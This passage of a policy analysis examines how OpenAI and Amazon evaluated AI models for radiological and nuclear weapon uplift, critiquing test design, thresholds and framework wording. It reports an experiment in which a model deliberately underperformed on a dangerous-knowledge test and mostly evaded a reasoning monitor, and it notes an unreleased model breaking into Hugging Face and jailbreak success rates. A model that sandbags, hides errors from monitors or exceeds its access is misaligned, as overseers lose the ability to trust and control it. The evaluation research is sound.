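| Knowledge is of little use without the material | Largely true | Also true, but the material is easier to get |

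Nuclear security follows a graded approach, in which the most dangerous material gets the strongest protection. Radioactive sources therefore get less protection than plutonium by design. They are also far more numerous, and they move around. An inspector could plausibly stress-test every site in a country that holds fissile material, but not every hospital, factory and delivery van with radioactive sources.

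The most relevant controls on radioactive sources are often human decisions, such as those of the licensing officials and sellers in GAO's undercover tests. The Forum's concern about manipulation therefore applies at least as well here as at a power plant, where deceiving an employee would defeat only one of several barriers. Its concern about combining public documents probably applies less, because nuclear plants generate long public records through licensing and environmental reviews, while the average hospital has published much less about how it stores its sources.

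Half of the Forum's conclusion still holds. Testing the physical and administrative controls on radioactive sources is worthwhile, and GAO's audits show that it can lead to improvements. GAO could extend its audits by checking whether licensing officials and sellers still recognize a false applicant helped by an AI model. The results would be more useful to a regulator than another score on a physics exam.

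The other half, that testing the controls could largely replace testing the models, doesn't apply to radiological devices. It assumes the material is so hard to get that help with later steps of the threat chain barely matters, and many radioactive sources are not that hard to get. Responsibility is also more scattered. A nuclear plant has armed guards and a regulator that considers sabotage, while a small company that inspects welds has a locked cabinet and can't be expected to keep up with each new generation of AI models.

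That is a reason to measure what the models add, which the workshops did not try to do for any weapon. It doesn't justify relying on safeguards in the models, because the point about open-weight models holds for RDDs too, and blocking public information achieves little if a search engine still provides it.

The Forum hopes to design evaluations that need no sensitive or classified information. This will be difficult for nuclear facilities, because a realistic test has to include defenses that operators keep secret. It should be easier for an RDD, because specialists without security clearances could write many of the questions and grade the answers. OpenAI has already published results from its own radiological and nuclear tests.

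## OpenAI's radiological and nuclear tests and its 2025 reclassification

In 2024 OpenAI tested its o1 model on radiological and nuclear weapons, using only unclassified information. It published the results that December in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model (OpenAI, 2024). Much stronger models have since replaced o1, so its scores are out of date, but the card gives more detail about testing for these risks than the NNSA or Anthropic has made public.

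Four months later, OpenAI moved "Nuclear and Radiological" out of the group of risks it tracks most closely. Its stated reasons were mostly about nuclear explosives.

### The tests of o1

| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert questioning | Nine experts held 42 conversations with a version that had no safety refusals | 32 conversations rated low risk, 10 medium |
| General nuclear knowledge | 222 multiple-choice questions | The released o1 beat GPT-4o, an earlier model, by 20% |
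| Expert knowledge | 87 harder multiple-choice questions | The released o1 scored 70% |

A senior member of OpenAI's national security team found the nine experts, who had worked in government and industry. The experts learned OpenAI's four risk levels (low, medium, high and critical) and took a 20-question quiz to confirm they understood them. Under the framework then in force, a "medium" model could meaningfully help people who were already experts, while a "high" one could enable someone with only basic training.

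The experts who held the 42 conversations at first rated four of them high. Other experts then reviewed those four and lowered them all to medium or low, for reasons the card doesn't give. OpenAI understandably reserved its scarce reviewers for ratings of high or above, so these reviews couldn't correct ratings that were too low. Readers also can't tell whether the four conversations were about spreading a radioactive source or enriching uranium.

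OpenAI rated the released version of o1 low for radiological and nuclear weapons, noting that it had refused every prompt that had led to a medium or high rating. The low rating depends partly on those refusals and not only on what the model knew, since almost a quarter of the conversations with the unprotected version were still rated medium. OpenAI was stricter about chemical and biological weapons, where as a precaution it rated both versions medium. Refusals can also fail, and in a public contest described in the same system card, about 6% of attempts to get harmful text out of o1 succeeded, though the contest covered violence and self-harm, not radiological weapons.

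OpenAI rated o1 medium for CBRN as a whole because the model could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat. Somebody who saw only that rating would have overestimated what OpenAI had found about radiological and nuclear weapons.

OpenAI acknowledged that its lack of classified information limited its assessment, and said a comprehensive evaluation would need the Department of Energy's involvement. This limitation matters much less for RDDs than for nuclear explosives.

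OpenAI withheld the questions, the transcripts and the experts' names from the card. Withholding the questions is sensible because they could help an attacker and would be useless as a test once they leaked into training data. OpenAI's reason for leaving out the scores for each topic is less clear.

### One score for ten topics

Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT, wrote both sets of questions. The 222 general questions range from reactor physics and enrichment to the theft of radioactive material, RDDs and the design of nuclear weapons. The 87 expert questions require unwritten professional knowledge, connections between fields or extra calculation. According to the card, they cover nine topics, but it lists ten:

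- radiological exposure
- the design of dispersal devices
- sabotage of nuclear power plants
- sabotage of other nuclear or radiological sites
- three topics on acquiring radioactive material
- avoiding radiation detectors
- enrichment technology
- improvised nuclear devices

A score of 70% on this set is about 61 correct answers. If the questions were split evenly across the ten topics, at eight or nine each, a model that answered everything correctly in seven topics and nothing in the other three would also get about 61. That model could answer many questions relevant to RDDs if the three topics it failed were enrichment, improvised nuclear devices and power plants, but far fewer if they were exposure, dispersal and one of the acquisition topics. The published score would be the same in both cases, although real models' results are rarely that uneven.

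The same problem affects comparisons between models. OpenAI reports a significant improvement on the expert set from GPT-4o to o1-preview, an early version of o1, and little change after that. OpenAI had trained the o1 models to reason at length before answering, which helps with calculation, so the gain might have come largely from questions about enrichment or weapon physics, but it might equally have come from questions about dispersal. A regulator couldn't tell from the card whether the risk from RDDs had risen between the two models.

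Ten separate scores wouldn't be reliable either, because with so few questions per topic, one lucky answer moves the score by more than ten percentage points. Scores for broader groups would work better. Five of the ten topics are about acquiring or using radioactive sources, and together they would have about 43 questions if the topics are equal in size. That is enough to distinguish a model that gets half of them right from one that gets 80%. OpenAI could publish a score for that group without revealing any questions.

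### Why 70% is weak evidence of uplift

OpenAI gives no human baseline for o1's 70%. For a biology test in the same card, also designed around unwritten knowledge, it reports that the median expert scored 57% and that the experts' most common answers scored 80%. On the radiological and nuclear questions, o1's advantage over people with a search engine would be five points if they scored 65%, but 45 points if they scored 25%.

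Guessing also inflates the score. The card doesn't give the number of possible answers to each question, but suppose there were four. If k is the share of questions to which the model knows the answer, and it guesses the rest, then

k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.70

so k is 0.60. The true share could be higher or lower, since partial knowledge lets a model rule out some of the options.

Even a perfect score would leave a good deal unknown, because a multiple-choice question supplies the topic and lists the correct answer among the options. A plotter has to work out which questions matter, recognize a wrong answer and act on the right one. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues showed that the gap between answering test questions and carrying out the work can be wide.

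Because so much about radiation is public, the most useful questions for RDDs are about unwritten professional experience, which a search engine would often fail to find. Hecla's set was meant to include such questions, but the card doesn't show how many of the 87 are of this kind or whether anyone tried to answer them with a search engine.

A low score would have been more informative than a high one, because a model that can't answer basic questions about a subject is unlikely to be much help with it. In a later policy document, *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says more generally that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that passing them doesn't establish it. At 70%, o1's score was too high to rule out a risk, and there was no baseline that could have confirmed one.

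OpenAI tested biology more thoroughly. Six biologists spent a week answering long questions with o1's help, and all six found it significantly more useful than the internet alone. Six people's impressions are weak evidence, but the test at least made the right comparison. OpenAI ran no equivalent test for radiological weapons.

A score of 70% would be even harder to interpret if it came from a current model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a 60-question biology test on which Astra, released in September 2026, scored 63%, or 90% if refusals count as correct answers. Refusals probably don't explain the 30% that o1 missed, because the version without safety training scored about the same. OpenAI also told Astra to do badly on purpose on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor that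 read only the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors. Astra was following instructions, so these experiments don't show that it underperforms on its own, but they do show that a very knowledgeable model can get a mediocre score.

### The move to a research category

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which abilities make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. When OpenAI tested o1, the framework had four categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cybersecurity, persuasion, and model autonomy. The version of 15 April 2025 has three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Nuclear and radiological weapons became one of five "research" categories.

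OpenAI announced the change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes tracked categories as areas where the company has "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". OpenAI tests for them before every major release and sets thresholds that trigger further protection. For research categories, OpenAI promises to work out how the harm might happen, develop better tests and share summaries "where feasible". It sets no threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons. The framework suggests only that OpenAI might respond to a dangerous capability by strengthening safeguards in consultation with the US government.

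Some protections remain after the 2025 reclassification. OpenAI says it still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons and tests whether they do. By contrast, it removed persuasion from the framework entirely. A LessWrong commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion should at least have become a research category.

OpenAI made this change because building a working nuclear weapon takes fissile material, specialized equipment, and extensive classified expertise. Only basic information about nuclear weapons is public. OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

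These reasons are sound for a nuclear explosive, but hardly any of them apply to an RDD. An RDD needs no fissile material, and Hecla had already written unclassified expert questions about dispersal devices. OpenAI calls the risks from radiological weapons "related but distinct" and says that its nuclear work informs its work on them. The only reason that bears directly on RDDs is that nuclear risks are likely to be much more severe, so OpenAI chose to research them first.

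### The five criteria applied to each weapon

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It has not published which of these criteria nuclear and radiological weapons failed to meet, or assessed the two separately. The conclusions below are therefore this report's own, based on applying OpenAI's definitions to the evidence on plots, materials and contamination.

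| Criterion | RDD | Nuclear explosive |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Possibly | Doubtful for a small group, less so for a state |
| Measurable | Largely | Only with classified information |
| Severe | No | Yes |
| Net new | Probably not, except perhaps for novices | Yes for a small group |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Partly | Yes |

**Plausible** means that there is an identifiable path by which frontier AI could enable severe harm. Read literally, this definition excludes RDDs because it requires severe harm. Severity is a separate criterion, so it is more informative to ask here whether AI could make the difference between an attack and no attack. It might for someone like James Cummings, but none of the documented plots clearly failed for lack of knowledge, so the path is possible but not well supported. A small group trying to build a nuclear explosive would still lack fissile material,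 however good the model's advice was. A state that already produced the material could benefit more, though it would also have its own physicists.

**Measurable** means that evaluators can build tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. For an RDD, specialists without security clearances can write questions, grade plans and compare people with and without a model, though these tests will always be indirect. For a nuclear explosive, OpenAI's own argument about classified information shows that a private company cannot build such tests. The NNSA can run them, so a government can measure the risk.

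**Severe** is the simplest of the five criteria. Sandia's highest estimate for a dirty bomb is far below OpenAI's threshold, while a nuclear explosive in a large city would far exceed it.

**Net new** means that the outcome was out of reach without frontier AI, using tools and resources such as those available in 2021. OpenAI's definition takes account of the scale of the harm, who causes it and what it costs them. Someone with training in radiation could find the relevant literature in 2021, so a model's help would not be new for that person. Because the definition considers who causes the harm, an RDD could still qualify if a complete novice with little money could not have succeeded in 2021 but now could, even though experts could always have managed it. Nobody has published a test that establishes this. By the same reasoning, a nuclear explosive built by a small group would be new, although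 states have built them for decades.

Under OpenAI's criterion, the baseline is the tools of 2021. Ordinary search engines now often put an AI-written answer above their results, so a trial that uses today's search engine as its baseline will find less uplift than one that reproduces the 2021 tools, and it won't match the criterion.

The **instantaneous or irremediable** criterion requires only one of the two. A nuclear explosion kills people immediately. After an RDD, people lose access to their homes and workplaces the same day, but most of the cost builds up over the following months, and cleanup can limit it. In Goiânia, the main cleanup took about six months. An RDD would meet the criterion on a generous reading because the disruption is immediate, but it would fail on a stricter reading because the billions in losses are neither immediate nor irremediable.

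An RDD thus fails the criteria for tracking mainly on severity and probably on novelty. A nuclear explosive fails mainly on measurability and, for small groups, on plausibility. Access to classified information could make nuclear risk measurable, but it would not change the damage an RDD can cause, which falls short of hundreds of billions of dollars, so RDDs could be tracked only if the severity threshold were lowered.

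Combining radiological and nuclear weapons in one category also makes the criteria harder to apply. A joint category can appear to meet criteria that neither weapon meets alone, because nuclear explosives are severe enough and RDDs are measurable enough. Or it can fail on measurability because of nuclear secrets, and evaluators then stop running radiological tests that they could have run. Something close to the second case happened in 2025. OpenAI was probably right, by its own standard, not to track RDDs, but the argument it published was about nuclear explosives.

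### "Creation" and "access"

The 2025 framework also defines the two risks differently. For radiological weapons, OpenAI is concerned that a model could "meaningfully counterfactually enable the creation of a radiological threat". For nuclear weapons, it is concerned that a model could "enable or significantly accelerate the development of or access to" a threat. A final phrase, "while remaining undetected", could apply to both risks or only to the nuclear one.

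The more important difference is that the radiological half of the definition omits access. A model would be providing access to radioactive material if it helped an impostor deceive licensing officials and sellers, as GAO's investigators did. The radiological half also omits acceleration, so a model that let a capable plotter finish in a week instead of a year might not count. An exposure device may hardly need "creating", because its source stays in one piece.

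On a more charitable reading, "creation" could include obtaining material, since nobody can create a radiological threat without it. The definition is only one row in a table, and whoever wrote it may have intended no difference. But evaluators design tests from definitions, and one who read this wording literally could leave out acquisition and release, which are both steps in a radiological threat chain. The questions for o1 were broader, with three of their ten topics on acquiring material.

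### Changes in 2026

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework explicitly names radiological attacks and accidents. It covers the "design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use" of the weapons or materials, which fixes the problem with the word "creation".

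It also uses a far lower harm threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. This is close to the definition in California's SB 53, which also counts serious injuries. A dirty bomb like those in Sandia's models would probably exceed the $1 billion threshold.

But the rest of the document describes no radiological capability above the first of OpenAI's three tiers of CBRN capability. Tier 1 covers models that add little to public information or give minor help to experts. A model reaches tier 2 if it can help a novice create "known biological or chemical threats", and the criteria for tier 3 concern highly dangerous new threats and the automated production of biological ones. A model that could reliably guide a novice through every step of an RDD attack would therefore not meet the description of tier 2, even though it would be far more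 capable than tier 1 describes.

OpenAI explains this with much the same passage about classified expertise and fissile material that it used in 2025, and says it is still researching how nuclear and radiological harm might occur. It could leave out RDDs as not severe enough when the threshold was hundreds of billions of dollars. That reason no longer applies at $1 billion, and OpenAI has not given another. The framework allows OpenAI to consider evidence beyond the tiers, so it could still act on a radiological risk, but outsiders don't know at what point it would.

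OpenAI is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported the plan on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The decision followed the discovery that Astra might have reached the critical level in cybersecurity, and a test in which an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither reason concerns radiological weapons. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked its mention of the framework to the April 2025 announcement, and the company does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

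The reclassification has visibly changed what OpenAI tests in public. The capabilities assessment in OpenAI's card for Astra covers the three tracked categories. It reports ten biology tests, two of which OpenAI is retiring, and no radiological or nuclear ones, so readers can't compare Astra with o1 on Hecla's questions. Running those questions again would take very little work. Astra might well get nearly all of them right, since OpenAI thinks some of its biology tests have become too easy for its models. That result would at least show that the field needs a harder test with a human baseline.

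### Other companies' frameworks

In 2025 three of OpenAI's competitors, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon, had frameworks with thresholds for a model's help with CBRN weapons, but none had a separate threshold for radiological harm. Anthropic has since narrowed its public terms to chemical and biological risks. Meta's 2025 framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, but not radiological or nuclear ones. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as one of the influences on its five criteria.

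Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 wording may be out of date. The wording is also weak evidence of what each company tests. A company whose framework names all four weapon types might run only biology tests, and one that leaves out radiological weapons may still train its models to refuse requests about them. Of the four companies, Amazon has the most detailed public evidence on radiological uplift, from a trial that compared people with and without access to a model.

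## Amazon's 2026 trial across four weapon types

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues published the Amazon trial in July 2026. They asked 527 people without expert training to plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack on paper, gave some of them an unreleased AI model to help, and had experts grade the plans. They confirmed what they call material uplift only in the radiological field.

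Very little earlier work is comparable to this trial. Gupta and colleagues list ten previous studies of AI uplift with human participants, nine of them about biology. The tenth, which Anthropic ran in 2024, mixed all four weapon types and found no significant uplift.

Amazon was testing its own model. Gupta and Mohanty are also named on the safety reports from Amazon's responsible AI team for its Nova models. Gary Ackerman, who also worked on the trial, had helped build both databases behind the trial's radiological and nuclear thresholds. A company has little to gain from announcing that its model helps people plan a radiological attack, so that part of the finding is more believable coming from Amazon, but the reassuring parts need a closer look.

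### Three groups and two kinds of uplift

The trial applied Amazon's 2025 safety framework, in which the company promises not to release a model that crosses its CBRN threshold without first adding suitable safeguards. A model crosses the threshold if it gives expert-level, interactive instruction that goes materially beyond public research and tools and would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". Gupta and colleagues turned this definition into four tests, for material uplift, expert-level quality, interactive instruction and reliability, and a model has to exceed all four to cross the threshold.

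They invited more than 7,000 people, mostly through universities and social media, and over 2,000 registered. Each person accepted into the trial worked on one weapon type, in one of three groups:

- Group A spent six hours writing a plan with internet access but no model, then came back for four hours to revise it with the model.
- Group B wrote a plan in six hours with internet access and never had the model.
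- Group C had the model from the start and also had six hours.

Gupta and colleagues call the trial randomized and tried to give each group a similar mix of people with and without experience using language models. Participants knew the model only as "FarSite", so they couldn't tell who had made it.

The three groups allow two comparisons. Generative uplift is the improvement when a model helps write a plan from scratch, which the trial measured by comparing group C's plans with plans written without the model. Revisionist uplift is the improvement when a model helps revise an existing plan, which the trial measured by comparing each group A participant's plan before and after the model's help. The two measures apply to people in different situations. Dhiren Barot already had a written proposal, while someone like James Cummings might have needed help with the whole plan.

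An ordinary search engine was a sensible baseline because Amazon's framework counts only help beyond existing tools and names internet search as an example. But other companies' chatbots were also public by then, and Gupta and colleagues note that Meta's policy includes "existing AI" in the baseline. Against that baseline, some or all of the radiological uplift might disappear, since a would-be attacker could have used another company's model. The trial measured the model's advantage over a search engine, so it can't show how much releasing the model would add to the help already available from other chatbots.

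### How the experts graded the plans

At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan. The technical experts judged the science at each step of the threat chain for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. The operational experts, who had backgrounds in terrorism research, the military, intelligence or policing, judged how likely the attacker was to succeed at the non-scientific work and how likely security forces were to intervene. All the experts then estimated the chance that the whole plan would work.

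The graders did not know which plans came from people with access to the model. Facilitators removed obvious clues, such as "the LLM told me", but they could hardly remove the fluent, well-organized style of a language model's writing. A grader might give such writing extra credit for completeness or guess where it came from. The instructions partly guarded against this by telling graders not to mark down bare bullet points if they included the necessary steps.

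The graders' expertise is a bigger concern for the radiological plans. A technical expert could qualify in this field with decades of experience in a nuclear reactor setting. Such a person knows a lot about radiation but may never have considered whether an improvised device would disperse anything. The radiological and nuclear panels had 11 technical experts each, and the study's total of 67 experts adds up only if they were the same 11 people. If so, each graded about 60 plans on average, and one unusually generous or strict expert could affect a good share of the results.

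For the main test, a gain had to be both statistically and practically significant. If m is the number of comparisons, the conditions for a single metric are

p < 0.05 / m, and gain ≥ 10% of the metric's range

Dividing by m (the Bonferroni correction) compensates for testing many metrics, a few of which will look "significant" by luck. The second condition screens out differences too small to matter. The threshold is one point on the 11-point scales for accuracy and completeness, or ten percentage points on a likelihood.

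A metric had to meet both conditions for generative uplift and again for revisionist uplift, but only one metric had to do so for the whole weapon type to qualify. A consistent one-point improvement in a plan's accuracy at a single step could therefore count as material uplift.

### The results by weapon type

| Weapon type | Group A | Group B | Group C | Model-assisted plans rated expert level | Mean rated likelihood of delivery | Threshold for delivery | Material uplift |
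|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 | 47 | 45 | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 45 | 45 | 49 | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 43 | 42 | 35 | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 45 | 44 | 46 | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

(The groups add up to 531, four more than the 527 participants that Gupta and colleagues report elsewhere.)

Only the radiological plans exceeded the thresholds on all four tests. The share of plans that reached expert level is the easiest result to misread, because it covers only plans made with the model and doesn't show how many people would have reached the same level with a search engine. Chemical plans had a slightly higher share than radiological ones, at 69%, yet the model produced no material uplift there. The threshold was also low, at 10% of plans, and all four weapon types exceeded it. Gupta and colleagues accept this, and describe expert-level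 instruction as something the model could do in every field.

The test for interactive instruction separates the weapon types even less. A conversation passed if any response in it contained one word from a list of instructional terms, such as "steps", and one from a list of scientific terms, such as "gram", so a bread recipe would pass. Participants held 6,829 conversations with the model, or about 19 for each plan, and a plan met the condition if any one of its conversations passed. In every field, between 96% and 98% of plans did.

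That leaves two tests that could tell the fields apart, material uplift and reliability. The rest of the argument depends on them.

The other three results are weaker evidence against a gain than a plain "no" suggests. For illustration, if ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20 and the researchers made 20 comparisons, a difference between a group of 35 and a group of 42 would have to reach about 14 points to be significant. Real gains of 10 or 12 points, which count as material under the second condition, would usually fall short of significance. The revisionist gain on the operational side of the chemical plans came close to significance, and a larger trial might have confirmed it.

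The biological result in particular may not apply to other models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts on biology tasks. Gupta and colleagues quote the gain in accuracy as more than fourfold. The Zhang study used several leading models and set computer-based tasks instead of attack plans, so its result doesn't contradict Amazon's. Amazon's trial doesn't show that AI generally helps more with radiological weapons than with biological ones.

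### Did the radiological gain meet both conditions?

The rule requires the same metric to improve both when people write a plan with the model (a generative gain) and when they revise one (a revisionist gain). Gupta and colleagues use the same rule in their main chart, coloring a metric red only if both gains are significant and large enough. They also mark the radiological field as passing. Taken at face value, that means at least one radiological metric showed both gains.

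Yet the paper's written description of the radiological result mentions only significant generative gains on technical metrics, and its top recommendation is to find out "why and where the model provided generative uplift". The results text names no metric that improved both ways. This need not be a contradiction, since one metric could have improved both ways while several others improved only for people starting from scratch. But it suggests that the revisionist result was the weaker of the two.

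The average likelihoods of delivery offer a partial check:

| Weapon type | Technical experts, plans written with the model | Technical experts, plans revised with it | Operational experts, plans written with the model | Operational experts, plans revised with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 12% | 11% | 17% | 28% |
| Biological | 7% | 7% | 21% | 29% |
| Radiological | 28% | 17% | 21% | 28% |
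| Nuclear | 8% | 9% | 14% | 14% |

Revised plans and plans written with the model from the start got almost the same technical ratings for three of the four weapon types. For radiological weapons, the plans written with the model from the start scored 11 points higher, even though the revisers had ten hours in total instead of six.

Delivery may have been the metric that passed. Revised radiological plans averaged 17%, so if revising added the required ten points or more, the same people's plans had averaged 7% or less the day before. If those earlier plans had averaged 14%, revising would have added only three points and failed, while writing from scratch with the model would have added about 14 and passed. The published averages are consistent with both cases. Another metric, such as accuracy at one step, may have met the rule instead.

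Perhaps revising helped less because people kept a poor idea from the first day and used the model to polish it, whereas someone starting fresh would have dropped it. Gupta and colleagues found significant changes in opposite directions in at least one field, so the model evidently doesn't improve every plan. The smaller benefit may also be due to chance, because group C had only 35 radiological participants, the smallest group in the trial.

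The revisionist comparison also has a design flaw. Only group A came back for a second session, and everyone in it had the model. Nobody spent four more hours revising a plan with just a search engine, so any improvement could come from the model, the extra time or a second look at the plan. The operational ratings look like an effect of time, because revised plans scored 7 to 11 points higher than plans written with the model in three of the four fields, even though both groups had used the model.

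This flaw weakens the chemical result most, because that result depended on revised plans. The main radiological finding comes from people who all had six hours, with or without the model, so extra time can't explain it. The generative gain is the better supported half of the finding, and it is a gain in the technical quality of written plans. In a table comparing their trial with earlier ones, Gupta and colleagues put the radiological result only "slightly above" the threshold.

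### A threshold based on three cases

The reliability test is meant to reflect the word "reliably" in Amazon's framework. Gupta and colleagues set the threshold for the radiological plans at 7%, because 3 of the 42 radiological plots in their historical data had reached use. They averaged the likelihood of delivery separately for the technical experts and the operational experts, then used the lower average. The radiological plans scored 23%, more than three times the threshold.

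The threshold is based on only three cases, but a more cautious threshold from the same data would have given the same verdict. The 95% interval for the historical rate extends to about 19%, which is still below 23%.

The larger problem is that 23% and 7% measure different things. The historical rate counts every recorded plotter who intended a release, including those who lost interest or were arrested early, while the experts graded a finished plan. A finished plan should be more likely to succeed than the average plot, whether or not a model helped write it.

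The test also rates model-assisted plans in absolute terms, without comparing them with plans by people who lacked the model. If plans written with a search engine had averaged 20%, the radiological field would still have "exceeded" the threshold by a wide margin, with the model adding only three points. That result would mostly reflect how optimistic the experts were about radiological attacks in general. The experts could also disagree widely. A third expert stepped in only when two estimates were at least 30 percentage points apart, so ratings of 5% and 30% for the same plan could stand, a gap more than three times the size of the threshold.

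The results are also harder to compare because each weapon type has its own threshold, which is lower where past attackers succeeded less often. Under these rules, a radiological plan with a one-in-ten chance of working would count as reliable, while a chemical plan with a one-in-two chance would not. All four weapon types would have reached the radiological threshold of 7%, the biological plans only just, and none would have reached the chemical threshold of 55%.

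The 7% bar is defensible as a trigger for more testing, but it is a stretch as a reading of Amazon's own threshold. The case for setting the bars this way is that when hardly anyone has ever managed something, a plan with even a modest chance of success is a real change, and a company deciding whether to add safeguards should err on the side of caution. That argument is about novelty, though, and a weapon that fails three times out of four isn't reliable in the ordinary sense of the word.

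### Why the nuclear result answers a different question

The radiological and nuclear groups weren't doing comparable work, so the table doesn't show that the model was more dangerous for radiological weapons than for nuclear ones. In the radiological group, 68% of plans were at expert level and the chance of delivery was 23%, compared with 26% and 8% in the nuclear group.

| | Radiological scenario | Nuclear scenario |
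|---|---|---|
| Role | Lone extremist | Black-market smuggler |
| Budget | $7,500 | $75,000 |
| Minimum education | Some relevant college coursework | None |
| Task | Carry out an attack | Acquire fissile material and move it across a border |
| Measure of success | At least 100 people exposed to dangerous radiation | Successful acquisition and transfer |

"Delivery" meant releasing material as intended in the radiological scenario, but getting smuggled material to its destination in the nuclear one. Amazon's framework covers producing and deploying a weapon, so even an excellent plan in the nuclear scenario could not have shown that the model met the framework's description.

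The expert-level shares have the same problem, because technical experts judged the quality of the science and a smuggling plan contains less science. A participant could produce an excellent nuclear plan, with sensible ideas about couriers and borders, in which a reactor engineer would find little expert-level science. The lack of an education requirement probably lowered the nuclear ratings further, while the larger budget should have raised them.

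The number of steps matters too. The radiological chain had no separate step for weaponization, that is, for turning material into a working weapon. Participants had to deal with it as part of some other step or could pass over it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step has a 70% chance of success. Four steps give

0.7⁴ ≈ 24%

and five give

0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

Adding one step lowers the overall chance by seven points, as much as the entire radiological threshold. The experts estimated the overall chance directly instead of multiplying the chances for each step, so the effect on their ratings may have been smaller. Still, part of the gap between weapon types could come from how the researchers divided up the task.

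The radiological goal was also measured in people exposed, whereas the chemical goal was measured in casualties and the biological goal in serious infections. Exposing people is much easier than injuring them. In Goiânia, officials found 249 contaminated people, nearly eight times the number who died or suffered burns. The historical threshold for mass casualties, 2%, comes from a past case with 50 casualties, so the trial compared a forecast of exposure with a threshold based on casualties.

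Experts put the chance of delivering a radiological device at 23% and the chance of a mass-casualty outcome at 21%, which implies that a device that worked at all would cause mass casualties about nine times in ten. That would be a remarkable claim about deaths or serious injuries, since the NRC expects most RDDs to cause neither. The ratings make more sense if the experts were mostly thinking about how many people would be exposed, so the 21% should not be cited as the chance of a hundred casualties.

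This doesn't undermine the comparison within the radiological field, where people with and without the model had the same role, budget and goal. But it means the trial can't be used to rank radiological against nuclear risk, although the ranking might well be right.

### The mitigation and the retest

Gupta and colleagues say that Amazon acted on the radiological result before releasing the model more widely. It added adversarial examples to the model's core training, aimed at the kinds of help the trial had identified, and updated the separate system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. A follow-up test with the same framework "confirmed that the mitigated model no longer exceeded the pre-specified thresholds".

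This is the right order of events, and few companies have published anything similar for radiological risk. But Amazon describes the retest in one sentence, without group sizes or scores. The original radiological test used 120 participants and a panel of experts. A repeat on that scale would be strong evidence that the model no longer helped, but a check with a dozen people would not, because the effect could easily not be statistically significant even if the model still helped.

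The reliability threshold makes the sentence harder to interpret. Mitigation can normally do no better than bring plans back to the level of the group without the model, because a user whose radiological questions are all refused still has a search engine. If that group's plans had an average rating above 7%, the mitigated model would still have exceeded the threshold, however well the safeguards worked. Either the unaided plans were below 7%, which would mean the original model had a large effect on delivery that "slightly above" understates, or the retest brought only some of the measures below their limits. The second reading is quite possible, because a model passes under Amazon's rule if it stays below the limit on just one test. Publishing the ratings for unaided plans would show which reading is correct.

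Training a model to refuse does not necessarily remove the underlying knowledge. Customers can further train Nova 2 Lite, one of the models Amazon has since released, on their own data. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns in its fact sheet *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025) that such customization can affect a model's safety, and tells customers to test the result themselves. In its framework, Amazon promises safeguards against malicious fine-tuning, but the published account of the retest doesn't mention a customized model.

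Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' ratings are only forecasts. They also expect the scoring and thresholds to need recalibration as ordinary tools improve. The trial was also limited to one scenario for each weapon type. A different radiological scenario, with another type of source or an attacker who worked in a hospital, might have produced more uplift or none.

### What Amazon reported about its other models

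The trial paper doesn't name the model. The most likely candidate is Nova 2 Lite, because Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) describe a very similar result in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*. They report that Nemesys Insights, a firm that tests AI models for national security risks, ran an uplift study across the four weapon types and found "a meaningful performance uplift in the radiological domain", in the scientific and technical parts of planning. The model was below the risk threshold for the other three weapon types.

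The two papers probably describe the same trial, so anyone counting evidence should avoid treating them as independent findings. Neither paper says the trial is the same, however, and some details differ. Krishna and colleagues report nearly 800 participants, while Gupta and colleagues had 527 usable participants and 67 experts. The larger figure may include people whose plans were unusable. The safeguards also sound different, since the Nova 2 Lite report mentions better filters and closer monitoring but does not mention new training or a retest.

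Amazon's earlier reports contain almost nothing on radiological weapons. In its first technical report on the Nova models, Amazon (2025) describes an exercise in which Nemesys had eight experts work in two teams for six hours on two scenarios. In one, a violent group obtained and used a radioactive source, and in the other, highly enriched uranium was smuggled. The later trial also mismatched a radiological attack with a nuclear smuggling operation, so this problem goes back at least to the earlier exercise. Amazon published no results from that exercise.

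In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) reported, under a heading that covered all four weapon types, that this larger model was safe to release. The expert test behind that verdict used 120 prompts, all about biology. The model answered 78 directly, including 44 that experts thought it should definitely have refused. The automated tests covered only biology and chemistry, as did the later ones for Nova 2 Lite. Nova Premier's tests would therefore have missed a radiological problem of the kind the trial found.

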